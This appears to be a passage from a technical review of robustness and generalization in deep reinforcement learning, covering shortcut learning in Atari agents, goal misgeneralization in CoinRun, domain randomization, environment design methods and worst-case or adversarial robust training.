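A saliency map can show that the ball's pixels affect the network's output without showing how. A network might use the ball to time its moves and the opponent's paddle to decide where to go, and the map would highlight both. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) tested explanations suggested by such maps by altering Atari games, and concluded that the maps are useful for exploring a policy's behaviour but not for explaining it. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*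 (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025), the 2019 paper also found that researchers had experimentally verified only 7% of such interpretations.

Beylier and colleagues combined the maps with behavioural tests. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. They defined each agent's attention to an object as the share of total saliency that falls on the object's pixels.

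Early in training, all four algorithms shifted attention from the bricks and the score display to the ball and paddle. DQN and its variant QR-DQN later shifted it back, until the bricks received about 60% of it. With PPO and A2C, the bricks' share stayed near 20%. Changing the colour of the bricks made DQN and QR-DQN fail almost completely, while PPO and A2C scored about as well as before. As a control, Beylier and colleagues recoloured the score display and a wall, which together covered about as many pixels as the bricks, and found no measurable effect on any algorithm.

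The training scores would not have revealed this difference. QR-DQN scored about 400 points, as PPO and A2C did, but was as fragile as DQN, which scored about 200. The attention pattern also appeared with three other methods of computing saliency.

However, DQN does not necessarily depend on the colour of the bricks. The DQN agent that Blüml and colleagues tested scored 144 in HackAtari's version of Breakout with all-red bricks, compared with 123 in the original. The agents came from different training set-ups, and the colour changes may have looked different to the networks. A researcher can use an attention profile to choose which object to alter first, but has to run the test on the policy that someone intends to deploy.

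Attention also predicted behaviour in a custom version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. Agents mostly went for the rewarded ball, which received more attention, but they still gave the unrewarded ball some attention and sometimes played it.

### Running past the coin

Shortcuts can also affect which goal a policy pursues. In the platform game CoinRun, the player crosses a newly generated level with obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin placed at random. The agents still avoided the dangers but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

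Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure separately. An agent that died or got stuck had a capability failure. They used the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where the agent missed the coin but still reached the end, because it had kept its skills and pursued the wrong goal.

The number of coins collected can be misleading here, because an agent running to the right will hit some of them by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that such an agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, and the small difference could come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from pursuing the coin.

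Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agents were pursuing instead of the coin. The coin had always been next to the end wall during training, so the agents might have learned to reach the wall or to go right. When the wall was made permeable, the agents went through it and kept going in all 114 cases where they reached it, which suggests they had learned to go right. The critic, the part of PPO that estimates returns, had learned a different proxy for the coin, even though it was trained together with the policy on the same reward. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

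Another experiment tested whether agents follow colour or shape. Agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then faced a maze with a red line and a yellow gem. They went to the gem 89% of the time. This is hard to call an error, since nothing in training had indicated which feature mattered. A designer who wants agents to follow one feature rather than the other has to include training cases that distinguish the two.

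In a third game, agents earned reward by opening chests, each of which required a key. Agents trained where keys were scarce learned to collect every key they could. When keys became plentiful, they still gathered all of them before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The agents had learned to treat collecting keys, a good way to earn reward in training, as a goal in itself.

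For a small grid, Langosco and colleagues turned the difference between a wrong goal and a lack of skill into a calculation. It compares two explanations of an observed path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over fixed rules of behaviour d

Here η is the probability given to each goal or rule before seeing the path. If the first sum is larger but the reward is low, the policy is probably pursuing a wrong goal. The probability of being goal-directed was above 99.9% for a policy that walked to where the goal used to be, and about 7% for one that had memorized a single route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in CoinRun the researchers relied on tests such as the permeable wall.

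The coin's fixed position in training was a cause of the failure, because placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agents much better at pursuing it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. Tasks differ in how strong a correlation must be before a policy exploits it. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that in language-model agents learning when to use tools, shortcuts largely disappeared once the cue matched the task less than about 80% of the time.

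### Learning rules about objects

Giving a policy a list of objects instead of pixels may prevent it from relying on accidental pixel patterns, but does not always make it robust. SCoBots learned the Pong shortcut from a clean list of objects, and the object-based agents in HackAtari still failed at most changes in gameplay. The system in *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) learns cause-and-effect rules about objects and uses them to plan, so it has no fixed policy that could become tied to one layout.

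A vision system first turns the screen into a list of entities, each with yes-or-no attributes such as its position or type. A *schema* is a rule that predicts an attribute or a reward at the next step if all of its conditions hold. One schema might predict a reward when the ball touches a brick of a certain colour. Several schemas can predict the same effect, and any one of them is enough. An object stays where it is unless a schema predicts that it will move. Each schema applies anywhere on the screen, so the system doesn't have to relearn how a ball bounces when a wall appears in a new place.

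The learning algorithm looks for a small set of rules that fits the recorded experience, by minimising

prediction error + C × number of conditions in the rules

where C sets the penalty for complexity. An exact solution would take too long to compute, so the algorithm adds one rule at a time. Each new rule must make no false predictions on the recorded data and explain cases that the earlier rules missed.

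To choose its actions, the system then works backwards from the reward:

1. Run the rules forward to find rewards that look reachable within a limited number of steps.
2. Choose the positive reward that would come soonest.
3. Trace back through the rules to find actions that lead to it, and try another reward if there are none.
4. Adjust the plan to avoid as many penalties as possible.
5. Carry out the actions and plan again.

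Kansky and colleagues compared this system with A3C, a forerunner of A2C that learns from many copies of the game at once. They gave one version of A3C only the pixels and another the pixels and object information. The table shows average scores on altered Breakout games without further training.

| Change to Breakout | A3C, pixels | A3C, pixels and objects | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
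| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| One group of bricks that keeps moving | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |
| Bricks that cost points fill one half | −3.8 | 1.6 | 5.8 |

In the last row, both systems had trained with good and bad bricks mixed at random. Schema Networks then tended to aim at the half with good bricks, while A3C showed no such tendency. This is the most direct evidence that Schema Networks had learned which colours cause a reward.

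Object information alone helped A3C in some games and made almost no difference in others, so most of the advantage must come from something else. Rules and planning are the obvious candidates, but the comparison has weaknesses. For the first four rows, A3C trained for only 200,000 frames, and Kansky and colleagues did not have its score on standard Breakout. Without that score, a reader can't tell whether A3C failed to generalize or had never learned the game well. The averaging favored A3C, since the researchers used the best two of its five runs on those games but all five runs of their own system.

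Schema Networks also had the advantage of perfect information about every object, in a game without random events. The learning algorithm can't handle contradictory data, such as the same situation followed by two different outcomes, which a camera on a real robot would produce constantly. The researchers had to remove such contradictions beforehand.

### Positions relative to the player

An object-based agent may still tie its behaviour to particular places on the screen, because most such agents receive each object's absolute position, measured from a corner. In the game Asterix, a player at (20, 40) with a cauldron at (25, 40) should move right, as should a player at (60, 80) with a cauldron at (65, 80). The network receives different numbers in the two cases and has to learn the same response twice.

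In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) subtract the position and velocity of one chosen object, the *anchor*, from those of every object. With the player as the anchor, the cauldron is at (5, 0) in both cases. They tried this with a simple network and with a transformer, a network that can process a varying number of objects in any order. They trained all the agents with PPO on 13 Atari games.

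| Agent | Score in the original games (human = 1) | Loss on HackAtari | Loss when the whole scene shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.69 | 7% | 88% |
| Simple network, absolute positions | 0.62 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple network, relative positions | 0.77 | 7% | 5% |
| Transformer, absolute positions | 0.54 | 30% | 50% |
| Transformer, relative positions | 1.10 | 4% | about 1% |

The results in the last column follow almost directly from the arithmetic, because shifting everything by the same amount doesn't change relative positions. The arithmetic didn't guarantee the gains in the original games and on HackAtari, which appeared with both kinds of network.

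The 4% loss doesn't mean that relative positions have solved HackAtari, since the pixel agent lost only 7% in the same study. In the human study, PPO lost more than half its performance in most of the variations. The two studies used different selections of games and variations, and Derstroff and colleagues summarised their results with the interquartile mean, which can hide a few complete failures.

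Performance depends heavily on the choice of anchor. In a simple chasing game, the transformer made 22.4 catches per episode with the player as the anchor and 20.7 with the target, but only 1.4 with a fixed landmark and 0.7 with an irrelevant moving object. With absolute positions it made 1.8. Positions measured from the landmark also stay the same when the whole scene shifts, but that property alone didn't help the agent learn. It needed positions measured from an object that mattered to its decisions.

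Derstroff and colleagues chose the anchors by hand and took perfect object positions from the console's memory. Relative positions also don't remove a misleading object. The shortcut SCoBots learned in Pong was a relative position, the distance between the two paddles.

### Whether the network or its training is to blame

Other researchers have replaced the network with a *programmatic policy*, a short program that a person can read, and reported that programs generalize better. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) revisited the tasks from these reports and changed how the networks were trained.

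One task was a car-racing simulator, TORCS. In the original experiments, programs drove safely on new tracks while networks crashed. The networks were faster on the training tracks, so Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that speed was the problem. The reward for a car moving forward can be written as

reward = V × (β cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|)

where V is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track and d its distance from the centre line. The original β was 1, and they lowered it to 0.5. For a car on the centre line at an angle of 30 degrees, the bracket changes from about 0.37 to −0.07. The original reward encourages this car to go faster, while the new one encourages it to slow down.

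On the easier training track, the average lap time rose from 54 to 77 seconds, longer than the program's 61. But 76% of the networks that had learned to complete this track could also complete one new track, and 69% could complete another. All the networks that had learned to complete a harder track could also complete both of its test tracks. The algorithm was the same as before, so the networks' earlier crashes don't show that a network is unable to represent a policy that generalizes.

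Training was unreliable, however. Only 13 of 30 runs learned the easier track, and only 4 of 15 learned the harder one. The percentages for new tracks leave out the failed runs. Someone who adopted the cautious reward would still need to train several networks and discard many of them.

In a second set of tasks, called Karel, an agent moves around a grid. It was trained on grids of 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 squares and tested on grids of 100 by 100. A network that saw the whole grid solved the small mazes but none of the large ones. Rajabpour and colleagues used a simpler network that received only the squares around the agent and its last action. The last action matters because an agent's surroundings can be identical whether it is climbing or descending a staircase. This network scored perfectly on the large grids in four of five tasks, while the programs did so in two. Because it saw only nearby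 squares, it could learn a strategy such as following the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size.

The Karel result suggests that the architecture was more to blame there than in racing. An earlier network with a built-in memory had also received only the nearby squares, but it failed on the large grids and often on the small ones, so limiting the input alone was not enough. The simpler network and the last action must have helped, although the experiment didn't test them separately.

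The third task, getting a car out of a parking space, remained difficult for every method. DQN succeeded in 86% of attempts with the gaps used in training and 18% with narrower ones. The programs' success rate fell less, from 26% to 16%, but was still slightly lower than DQN's in the narrower gaps.

Rajabpour and colleagues expect programs to have a real advantage on problems that require an organised memory, such as a list of places still to explore. They built mazes with few walls, where following a wall doesn't work. A search program that used a language model to write code produced a standard path-finding algorithm, which solved mazes of any size. A network with memory, trained with PPO, averaged 0.09 out of 1 on the small mazes and 0.11 on the large ones. The network never learned the task, so this comparison shows a failure of training. A test of generalization would need a network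 that could solve the small mazes. The path-finding algorithm also assumes that the agent can jump between distant squares while it searches.

These experiments make it harder to conclude directly from one network's failure that networks in general are limited. Kansky and colleagues varied A3C's input but not its reward or the size of its view, so their scores don't show how much a better training set-up would have reduced Schema Networks' lead in Breakout.

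## Training on varied environments

A policy trained with one camera angle and one coefficient of friction gets no practice with any others. Engineers can provide that practice by varying the environment between episodes to include the changes the policy is likely to face. They have to decide what to vary, how widely, and on what schedule.

### The objective

Ordinary training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return J(π, e) in a single environment e. Training on varied environments draws e from a probability distribution ρ, which the designer chooses, and looks for the policy with the highest average over those draws:

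maximize E[J(π, e)] over policies π, with e drawn from ρ

The simulator usually samples new environment properties from a set of ranges at the start of each episode, and the learning algorithm stays the same. Testing the agent within those ranges measures only how well it interpolates.

The choice of ρ affects which policy has the highest average score. Suppose the floor is slippery in one episode out of ten. A policy that scores 900 on dry floors and 0 on slippery ones averages 810, which beats a careful policy that scores 800 on both. If the floor is slippery in two episodes out of ten, the first policy averages only 720, and the careful one does better.

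Some properties, such as the colour of a wall, don't affect which action is right. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) explains that varying such a property helps because minimizing the average error over many random values encourages the network to ignore it. Friction does affect which action is right, so a policy needs either a compromise that works tolerably at every value or some way to work out the current value and adjust.

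### Varying appearance

Domain randomization means training in environments whose properties are drawn at random from set ranges. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used it to train networks that locate an object on a table. These networks learned from labelled simulated images rather than rewards, but a camera-based robot policy trained in simulation must also handle the difference between simulated and real images.

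Each simulated image had new lighting, a slightly different camera position and up to ten distracting objects. The surfaces had random colours, gradients or checker patterns, so the scenes did not look like a real room. On 480 real webcam images, the networks located objects with an average error of about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. A robot using two of the networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

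Tobin and colleagues then left out parts of the randomization. Without distracting objects in training, the average error on cluttered tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, but the error for an object on its own hardly changed. Keeping the camera fixed had a smaller effect, and removing random image noise had almost none. Accuracy also fell sharply when training used fewer than 1,000 different textures.

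A network can perform well in simulation and still need randomization to work on a real robot. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (OpenAI, 2019) compares versions of the vision network that estimated the cube's position and orientation. Without randomization, the error in orientation was 4.0° in simulation but 128.8° on real images, which made the network useless on the robot. With randomization, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°, respectively.

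### Varying physics

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm in simulation to push a puck to a target. They varied 95 properties, including the mass of each part of the arm, the puck's friction, the table's height, the delay between actions and the sensor noise. Most properties stayed fixed within an episode, but the delay and the sensor noise changed at every step.

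They compared networks with and without memory. A network with memory can infer the physics from how the puck responded to earlier pushes. The table gives success rates. The simulated tests used randomized physics for every policy.

| Policy | Simulation | Real robot | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, randomized training | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last eight steps as extra input, randomized training | 87% | 70% | 20 |
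| No memory, randomized training | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, ordinary training | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence for randomization because those policies used the same kind of network. There were few trials, but a 67-point gap is very unlikely to be luck. The benefit of memory is less certain. Peng and colleagues also attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which changed how it slid, and the policy with memory still succeeded 91% of the time.

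Fixing one group of properties at a time during training showed which ones mattered. Success on the real robot fell from 89% to 64% when the masses of the arm's parts were fixed, and to 48% when the puck's friction was fixed. It fell further, to 29%, when the delay between actions was fixed, and to 25% when sensor noise was left out. Varying only the weight and friction of objects would therefore have missed the two largest effects.

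### How widely to vary each property

Peng and colleagues set their ranges by hand. For example, the mass of each part of the arm ranged from a quarter to four times its default value. They sampled masses on a logarithmic scale, so half the samples were lighter than the default, compared with only a fifth under uniform sampling over the same range. Other researchers have used measurements to adjust the ranges until a policy behaves similarly in simulation and on the robot, according to *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020).

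Hand-tuning gets harder as the number of properties grows. For the Rubik's Cube hand, OpenAI used *automatic domain randomization*, which widens the ranges as the policy improves:

1. Start with a single environment, based on measurements of the real hand. Every range has zero width.
2. Choose one property at random and set it to the lower or upper limit of its current range. Draw the other properties from their own ranges.
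3. Run the policy and record how many goals it reaches.
4. When there are enough results for that limit, average them. If the average reaches a high threshold, move the limit outwards by a fixed step. If it falls to a low threshold, move the limit inwards.
5. Meanwhile, keep training the policy on environments drawn from the current ranges.

Testing at the limits matters because an average over the whole range could hide poor performance at its edges. To track the overall breadth of the d ranges, the OpenAI team used

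breadth = (1/d) × Σ ln(upper limit − lower limit)

Doubling the width of every range adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to this number.

The team hypothesized that very varied training would force a policy with memory to learn how to adapt. A network of limited size can't store a separate solution for every environment, so it would do better to learn a general way of adjusting to whichever one it is in.

Training for the cube used roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience and ran for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines. The engineers changed the simulator, the hyperparameters and the network along the way, and rarely restarted from scratch. The hand's performance is therefore evidence about one policy and provides little evidence about training robustness.

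Automatic widening also leaves the designer to make the most important choice, which parameters to vary. It can determine how much friction a policy tolerates only if someone has included friction among those parameters.

### Generating new levels

Physical properties are usually numbers with a range, but a game level or a maze has a layout. *Procedural generation* uses a program to randomly build a nearly unlimited supply of layouts.

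Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built 16 games this way, known together as Procgen. To find out how many training levels a policy needs to generalize, they trained PPO on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, always for 200 million steps, and tested the policies on new levels. In almost every game, policies trained on small sets scored much better on their training levels than on new ones. Policies began to generalize at around 500 training levels, but some games required as many as 10,000 to close the gap.

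In many games, once the training set passed a certain size, training on more levels also improved policies' scores on the training levels themselves. In supervised learning, by contrast, a larger training set is usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set of levels acts as a natural curriculum, because skills learned on the easier levels help with the harder ones.

Another experiment shows that a training score can be misleading. The agents trained on levels in a fixed order, restarting from the first level whenever they failed, roughly as in a traditional Atari game. In most games they became competent at the first several levels. When the levels came in random order, their scores showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

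Varied levels make training harder. A small network often used for Atari almost completely failed to train on Procgen, while larger networks learned faster and generalized better. Rainbow, an extension of DQN, learned nothing worthwhile with its default hyperparameters. It improved greatly when Cobbe and colleagues averaged its updates over eight parallel copies, but its results were still much less consistent than PPO's. Adding variety to improve model robustness may therefore lead to more failed training runs.

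### Choosing levels at the edge of the agent's ability

A random generator produces many levels that are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. *Unsupervised environment design* is a family of methods that choose the levels automatically, usually with an estimate of *regret*:

regret of π on level e = (best possible return on e) − J(π, e)

Suppose an agent scores 98 out of 100 on an easy level, 30 out of 100 on a harder one, and 0 on a level that nobody can complete. Its regret is 2 on the easy level, 70 on the harder one and 0 on the impossible one. Choosing the level with the highest regret selects the harder one, where the agent has the most room for improvement, whereas choosing the level with the lowest score would select the impossible one.

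The best possible return is usually unknown, so the methods have to estimate regret. One common estimate, *positive value loss*, uses the agent's own predictions. At each step t, the prediction error is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where rₜ is the reward, V(s) is the predicted return from situation s, and γ is the discount factor. The method adds up the errors from each step onwards, giving less weight to later ones, and replaces any negative total with zero. The average of these totals over the episode is the estimate. It is large when the agent keeps doing better than it predicted, which suggests that it is still learning on that level. An alternative uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level in place of the best possible one.

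Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, argue that positive value loss leaves out part of the regret. An agent can also lose return because it misjudges what its actions will lead to. TRACED therefore trains a second network to predict the next observation, and adds its average error to the estimate:

estimated regret = positive value loss + α × average prediction error

TRACED also estimates how much practice on one level helps with others. After the agent trains on a level, TRACED measures how far estimated regret fell, on average, across the levels that the agent replays next. Cho and colleagues call this *co-learnability*. Each level's score is its estimated regret plus β times its co-learnability. TRACED ranks the levels by score and picks those near the top more often. Ranking prevents one level with an extreme score from taking over training. TRACED creates new levels by making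 small edits to existing ones, a technique from an earlier method called ACCEL.

Cho and colleagues trained PPO agents on generated mazes and tested them on 12 mazes not used in training, using ten seeds. After 10,000 updates, agents trained with TRACED solved the test mazes in 66% of attempts, and those trained with ACCEL in 54%. Robust PLR, a third method that replays randomly generated levels with high estimated regret, reached 65% after twice as many updates. TRACED's advantage over robust PLR is therefore mostly speed, since training took about 14 hours rather than 32. On much larger mazes, 51 squares across, TRACED's agents solved 27% and ACCEL's 9% after 10,000 updates.

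It's less clear which part of TRACED is responsible. In one experiment, success fell from 70% to 40% without the prediction error and to 65% without co-learnability. A second experiment removed each part by setting its weight, α or β, to zero. This should have been equivalent, but success was 60% without the prediction error and 50% without co-learnability. The full method did best both times, but the experiments disagree about which part matters more. The weights also matter a great deal, since setting α to 100 instead of 1 reduced success to 7%. Cho and colleagues tuned α and β for their own method and mostly took the other methods' settings from earlier code.

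Prediction error can be misleading when the environment is random. If an enemy moves by chance, the agent cannot learn to predict its moves, so prediction error may stay high and the level may still seem worth training on after the agent has mastered it.

### Altering the images instead of the environment

*Image augmentation* changes the agent's observations but not the environment. For example, a program may shift each training image by a few pixels or blend another picture into it. This takes little compute and requires no control over a simulator, but it can't prepare a policy for a heavier load or a slower motor.

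The amount of alteration matters here too. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) added augmentation to TD-MPC2, which plans by predicting several steps ahead, so an error in reading one image can grow with each prediction. The method applies small shifts to every starting image, blends other pictures into half of them, and trains the network to make the same predictions with or without the blending. The agents trained on clean images, and in zero-shot tests with new backgrounds, lighting and camera angles, the average score on six control tasks rose from 599 to 778. Blending every image gave 48% of VIGOR's performance, compared with 77% for plain TD-MPC2, so blending them all appears to have been worse than using no augmentation.

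### Ranges that are too wide or miss the change

Very wide ranges can stop a policy from learning. Cho and colleagues also trained a simulated two-legged walker on terrain with eight adjustable properties, such as the height of stumps and the width of pits. Agents trained on randomly drawn terrain succeeded in 6% of attempts across six test terrains after 10,000 updates, and 3% after 20,000. On the most basic terrain, their success rate fell from 35% to 16% between those two points. ACCEL's agents, which mostly trained on easy terrain at first, solved the basic terrain 98% of the time after 10,000 updates, so the task was learnable and the random mixture seems to have been too hard to start on. Cho and colleagues collected experience with four parallel copies of the environment instead of the 16 used in earlier work, so agents trained on random terrain might do better with more data.

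Even if training succeeds, the policy may be too cautious. Packer and colleagues point out that a robust policy may perform worse in many versions of an environment to avoid failing in a few. A walking robot that might step on ice has a reason to walk slowly everywhere. Memory can reduce this loss of performance if the robot can tell from its last few steps whether the ground is slippery. If it can't tell, it has to use the same gait on ice and on dry ground.

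Training environments can also vary widely in every respect except the one that changes later. Tobin and colleagues trained some networks on thousands of random textures but no distracting objects, and clutter still caused errors. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, agents given enough training time and enough generated levels of the game CoinRun learn to play nearly perfectly on all its levels. But similar agents ran past the coin when Langosco and colleagues moved it from its fixed place at the far right, and more levels from the same generator would not have helped.

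### When noise in training helps

*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) shows that adding random noise to the environment can make a policy less robust, even though it seems an easy way to prepare the policy for changes that nobody has listed. The paper uses John Doyle's 1978 example from control theory, in which a controller has to stabilize a simple unstable system using noisy measurements of only part of its state. The controller with the best average score is extremely fragile, since the system becomes unstable if it responds to commands just 0.07% more strongly than expected, or about 2% more weakly. A policy found by a simple form of reinforcement learning was nearly as fragile, with limits of about 1.1% and 3.7%.

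An engineer might try to fix this by adding *process noise*, random pushes on the system during training. In Doyle's example, stronger process noise makes the safety margins even smaller. The size of the pushes doesn't depend on what the controller does. To counteract them, the best controller relies more on its latest measurement and reacts more sharply, which is dangerous when the system responds more strongly than expected.

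Venkataraman and Seiler instead multiplied each of the controller's commands by 1 + δ, where δ is a random number between −b and b. With b = 0.2, a command of 10 has an effect of between 8 and 12. The error is now proportional to the command, so training penalizes a controller that depends on large, precise corrections. As they raised b from 0 to 0.4, the margins grew but the average score in normal conditions got worse. The same trade-off appeared in a simplified model of a flexible aircraft.

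These were small linear systems, and the policies had four or six adjustable parameters instead of a neural network. The result shows that process noise doesn't always help, and it's most relevant when a policy receives only part of the state and the real system may respond differently from the simulated one. It isn't evidence against adding noise that matches a real disturbance. Sensor noise made a large difference for Peng and colleagues because the real robot's sensors were noisy too.

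Agents tested in a noisy environment can do better if they trained without noise than if they trained with exactly the same noise. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, compare this to learning tennis indoors before playing in the wind. They rebuilt Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout as small grid games and made 60 variations. In many of these, they added noise to the probabilities that determine what happens after each action, so that normally impossible events sometimes occurred. They then compared agents trained in the noisy game with agents trained in the clean game, testing both in the noisy one.

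In several variations, but not all, the agents trained without noise scored higher in the noisy game than the agents trained in it. The same happened when the ghosts in Pac-Man could teleport during the test but had moved normally in training. The result seems to depend on what the agents explored. The agents trained without noise did as well or better when both groups had tried mostly the same actions in the same situations, but training in the noisy game tended to produce higher scores when their experience differed more. The relationship was modest, with rank correlations of magnitude 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong.

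If an agent finds the best possible policy for the noisy game, no agent trained elsewhere can outperform it there. The agents trained with noise must therefore have fallen short of that policy after their 1,000 practice games, most likely because random events made it harder to tell which actions were good. So the effect is probably a failure of training and may shrink with more practice. The main results come from agents that store a separate value for every situation in a table. Bono and colleagues also tried DQN, but they leave open whether the finding extends to deep reinforcement learning.

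An engineer with limited training time may do better to leave noise out at first if it mainly obscures the effects of actions, but if it leads to situations that need a different response, the policy has to practise in them. Automatic domain randomization starts with a single environment and adds variety only once the policy performs well. This could provide the benefits of both approaches, but Bono and colleagues did not test such a gradual schedule.

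## Training against the worst case

A policy trained for the best average can fail badly in a few environments if it does well enough in the rest. Robust reinforcement learning aims for the best worst-case score instead:

maximize min J(π, e) over policies π, where the minimum is over all environments e in a set U

The designer chooses the *uncertainty set* U, which contains the conditions considered possible, such as every level of floor friction between two limits. Unlike domain randomization, this doesn't require a probability for each level.

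Two invented policies show how the choice of objective matters.

| | High friction | Medium friction | Low friction | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100 | 95 | 30 | 75 | 30 |
| Policy B | 75 | 72 | 65 | 71 | 65 |

A does better on average, but B does better in the worst case. A is the better choice for a robot that is rarely on a slippery floor and can fall without doing harm. B makes sense if a fall would be expensive, or if nobody knows how often the floor will be slippery.

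### Worst-case value updates

The worst-case version of the usual value update, called the robust Bellman update, uses the least favourable response the environment could give:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min E[V(s′)], where the minimum is over all p in P(s, a) and s′ is drawn from p

Here P(s, a) is the set of ways the environment might respond to action a in situation s. Suppose a step earns a reward of 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the next situation is worth 50, 40 or 10 depending on the floor. The worst-case update gives the step a value of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Averaging over the floors would give 31.

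This calculation relies on an assumption called *rectangularity*, which allows the worst response to be different for every situation and action. Without it, the same friction would have to apply to every step, and the algorithm could not find the minimum one step at a time. Under rectangularity, each update multiplies the largest difference between any two sets of value estimates by at most γ, so the estimates converge on a single answer. If γ is 0.9, an error of 100 falls to at most 90, then 81. A neural network only approximates each update, which adds further errors.

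Rectangularity also makes the objective more pessimistic than the designer may have intended. It allows a floor that is slippery under the left foot and sticky under the right, even if every floor in U has uniform friction.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine et al., 2019) adds the worst-case update to maximum a posteriori policy optimization (MPO), an algorithm for continuous control. The agent acts only in the original environment. For each update, three altered simulators (with different pole lengths, for example) calculate the state the agent's action would have led to, and the update uses the lowest of the three states' values. A milder "soft-robust" version uses the average of the three values.

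On nine simulated control tasks, each repeated five times, the robust agent outperformed the ordinary one when the tasks changed in ways neither had trained on. The soft-robust agent beat the ordinary one on eight of the nine but did not outperform the robust agent. The robust agent had effectively seen more outcomes per step, so Mankowitz and colleagues gave the ordinary agent three times as many episodes on two of the tasks, but the extra training did not improve its performance and sometimes made it worse.

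Mankowitz and colleagues also compared their method with domain randomization on the same two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. For domain randomization, three copies of the ordinary agent each practised in one of the altered simulators, and training averaged their errors. The robust and soft-robust agents both did much better. They credit the worst-case objective, but the soft-robust agent also averages over the three simulators, so that objective can't be the whole explanation. Domain randomization usually draws from continuous ranges instead of three fixed settings, so the experiment is weak evidence that worst-case updates are better in general.

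The choice of uncertainty set strongly affected performance. The pendulum agent trained with lengths of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres and was tested at 1.5 to 1.7 metres. It scored higher when the researchers moved the longest training length closer to the test lengths, so the worst-case update still depends on someone anticipating roughly what will change.

### An opponent that applies forces

Instead of calculating the worst case at each step, a second network can learn to produce it. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, the method of Pinto and colleagues, the opponent receives the negative of the policy's reward, so every point that the policy loses is a point gained by the opponent. Training alternates between them:

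1. Freeze the opponent and train the policy while the opponent pushes the robot.
2. Freeze the policy and train the opponent to push in more damaging ways.
3. Repeat, then discard the opponent when training ends.

The designer limits the size of the pushes. In the version Chen and colleagues tested on Hopper, for example, the opponent pushes the foot with a force of 5 newtons. *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) credits Pinto with observing that forces can also represent changes in friction or mass. A heavier leg, for instance, behaves somewhat like a leg with a constant downward pull.

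Another approach lets the opponent interfere with the policy's commands. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020) describes a version in which the robot carries out a mixture of the two players' actions:

executed action = (1 − δ) × policy's action + δ × opponent's action

With δ = 0.1, commands of 1 from the policy and −1 from the opponent produce an action of 0.8. A larger δ gives the opponent more control.

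### Why two-player training can be unstable

The goal of this training is an equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own behaviour. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) notes that an equilibrium always exists if the numbers of states and actions are finite. However, finding one can be prohibitively hard with the kinds of objective typical of deep reinforcement learning, according to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023).

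Training a policy against an opponent can fail to converge, even in a simple game where the policy controls a number x, the opponent controls a number y, and the return is x times y. The policy raises x whenever y is positive, and the opponent lowers y whenever x is positive. The equilibrium is at zero for both. If they start anywhere else and update simultaneously with a step size of 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium grows by about 64% over 100 updates. If they take turns, they circle the equilibrium without converging to it. A walking robot can go through a similar cycle, learning to brace against pushes from the left, then from the right, and losing each skill while it learns the other.

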